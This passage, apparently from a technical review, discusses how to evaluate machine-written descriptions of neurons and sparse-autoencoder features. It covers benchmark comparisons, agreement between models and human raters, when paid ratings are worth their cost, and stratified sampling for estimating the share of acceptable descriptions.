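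A classifier's output neurons have known correct descriptions, and MILAN did worse on them than a newer method. But these neurons are unusually easy to describe, because training makes each one respond to a single named class. A method that does well on them may still fail on a polysemantic neuron in an earlier layer.

Researchers can also test explainers on artificial examples with known answers, such as OpenAI's neuron puzzles, the artificial units in the SASC experiments, and the functions in the FIND benchmark. These tests show whether an explainer can find a rule when there is one. But the designers had to choose rules they could write down, so the tests can't show how often real neurons follow rules that fit in a sentence.

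Another test in the supplement to *Beyond Top Activations* asks whether descriptions help find useful neurons. For each class in an image collection that ResNet-50 was not trained on, the researchers chose the neuron whose description was most similar to the class name, then measured how well its activation picked out that class:

| Image collection | Linear Explanations | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | Describe-and-Dissect |
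|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (AUC) | 0.787 | 0.763 | 0.751 | 0.697 |
| CIFAR-100 (AUC) | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.733 | 0.723 |
| Places365 (AUC) | 0.727 | 0.726 | 0.679 | 0.692 |

Linear Explanations again comes first, though its lead on Places365 is tiny. This test is closer to how people would use descriptions, but it only examines the neurons it selects, so a wrong description lowers the score only if it resembles a class name.

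### How far models agree with people

Li and colleagues had a language model judge how similar a new description was to an existing label, on a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. They report 81.25% agreement with people but don't give the number of cases next to that percentage. Since 81.25% is 13/16, the number of cases is presumably a multiple of 16. The standard error would be about 10 percentage points with 16 cases and about 3 with 160.

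Like the 100 preference comparisons mentioned earlier, this tests only whether two descriptions mean the same thing. The judge can be right about that even if both descriptions are wrong about the feature. It is more relevant to compare automatic scores with human ratings of how well descriptions fit the text. For fuzzing, the correlation between the two was 0.69 over 81 descriptions, which is useful for comparing methods but leaves many individual cases in doubt.

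For images, the automatic SigLIP test and the ratings-only columns of the crowd study both rank Linear Explanations first and CLIP-Dissect second on each network. On the transformer, they rank the remaining three methods in opposite orders, although the differences between the human scores are small enough to be due to chance.

The supplement also estimates when human ratings are worth paying for:

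| Ratings per description | Most accurate method |
|---|---|
| under 100 | SigLIP alone |
| 100 to 1,000 | ratings combined with SigLIP |
| over 1,000 | ratings only |

At 0.4 cents per rating, the boundaries are $0.40 and $4 per description. They come from ten neurons with fairly clear ImageNet concepts, which SigLIP should handle well. In a field that SigLIP handles less well, human ratings would probably become worthwhile at a much lower cost per description.

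### Choosing which neurons people see

In its early days, Neuronpedia, now a large source of machine-written labels, relied on volunteers to label neurons. Volunteers save money, but if they choose their own neurons, they may prefer those with an obvious theme. Their labels would then be weak evidence of the quality of descriptions across the whole network. Assigning neurons at random would avoid this problem but might bore the volunteers.

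People could also write one label for each group of similar neurons. Li and colleagues' nearest-neighbour results give some idea of how well this might work, although they didn't test it as a way to save human labour. When a feature was given the label of the most similar of about 4 million features, the copied label kept 78% of the simulation score of the feature's own label (calculated). With under 1% of the features labelled, it kept only about 44%. Sharing labels therefore works best when the members of each group are very similar, but grouping that strictly saves less work. Single neurons may also have fewer close matches than sparse autoencoder features.

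A third option is to send people only the neurons whose descriptions have low automatic scores. In 2024, EleutherAI proposed something similar, which was to start with methods that need little compute and use more compute-intensive automatic ones where those disagree. It presented this as an untested idea for future work.

This would direct effort to descriptions that are probably wrong, but it has two weaknesses. In the Llama study by Choi and colleagues, the expert tended to score low on the same neurons as the explainer, so people may spend much of their time on neurons that nobody can describe well. High-scoring descriptions can also be wrong. Huang and colleagues found that even GPT-4's best-scoring descriptions covered many inputs that did not activate the neuron.

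An invented example illustrates the second weakness. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 descriptions have low scores and 180 of those are wrong, as are 105 of the other 700. People who check only the low-scoring descriptions will find 63% of the errors, but they won't learn that 15% of the descriptions they skipped are wrong. Some of the checks should therefore go to a random sample of high-scoring descriptions.

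### How many descriptions to check

To estimate the share of acceptable descriptions, people need to check a random sample by a standard that they fixed beforehand. If a share $p$ of $n$ descriptions is acceptable, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If 80 out of 100 descriptions are acceptable, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 100} = 0.04$, or 4 points, so the true share is probably between about 72% and 88%. Halving the standard error to 2 points takes four times as many checks, or 400 descriptions. At $2.16 each, the cost rises from $216 to $864. A random sample of 100 neurons gives almost the same precision for a network of 10,000 neurons as for one of 4 million.

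The sample should be stratified by layer, which means drawing a fixed number of neurons from each layer or group of layers. Otherwise the largest layers dominate the result. Take a network with four groups of layers and invented shares of acceptable descriptions:

| Layers | Neurons | Acceptable descriptions | Expected number in a random sample of 100 | Number in a stratified sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
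| first group | 64 | 40% | 7 | 25 |
| second group | 128 | 60% | 13 | 25 |
| third group | 256 | 80% | 27 | 25 |
| fourth group | 512 | 90% | 53 | 25 |

Overall, 80% of the descriptions are acceptable, but most of those for the early layers are wrong. Seven neurons from the first group are too few to show this reliably, since the standard error for that group would be about 19 percentage points. Checking 25 reduces it to about 10 points, while the standard error for the whole network stays at about 4. The overall estimate must then weight each group's result by its number of neurons in the network, because pooling the 100 answers would give 67.5% instead of 80%.

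A larger sample doesn't correct for careless checkers. If checkers misjudge 23% of correct descriptions and 23% of incorrect ones, the same error rate as the crowd had in recognising concepts, they will accept about 66% of descriptions when 80% are correct ($0.8 \times 0.77 + 0.2 \times 0.23$). Researchers can measure this error by mixing in descriptions of other neurons, which checkers should nearly always reject, and descriptions that experts have already confirmed are correct.

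For text, a checker needs to see excerpts from the whole range of activations, as well as some that don't activate the neuron. EleutherAI's detection test already selects such excerpts and shows them to a language model five at a time. People could do the same task on a sample, which would also show how often the language model agrees with them.

The neurons sampled for checking must stay out of the explainer's training data. An explainer can memorise its labels, as the most flexible adapter did in the experiments by Pepper and colleagues, and would then do better on those neurons than on the rest. Researchers working with sparse autoencoder features should also remove close matches of the sampled features. If they change the prompt or retrain the explainer because of what the checkers found, they need a new sample to measure whether the descriptions have improved.
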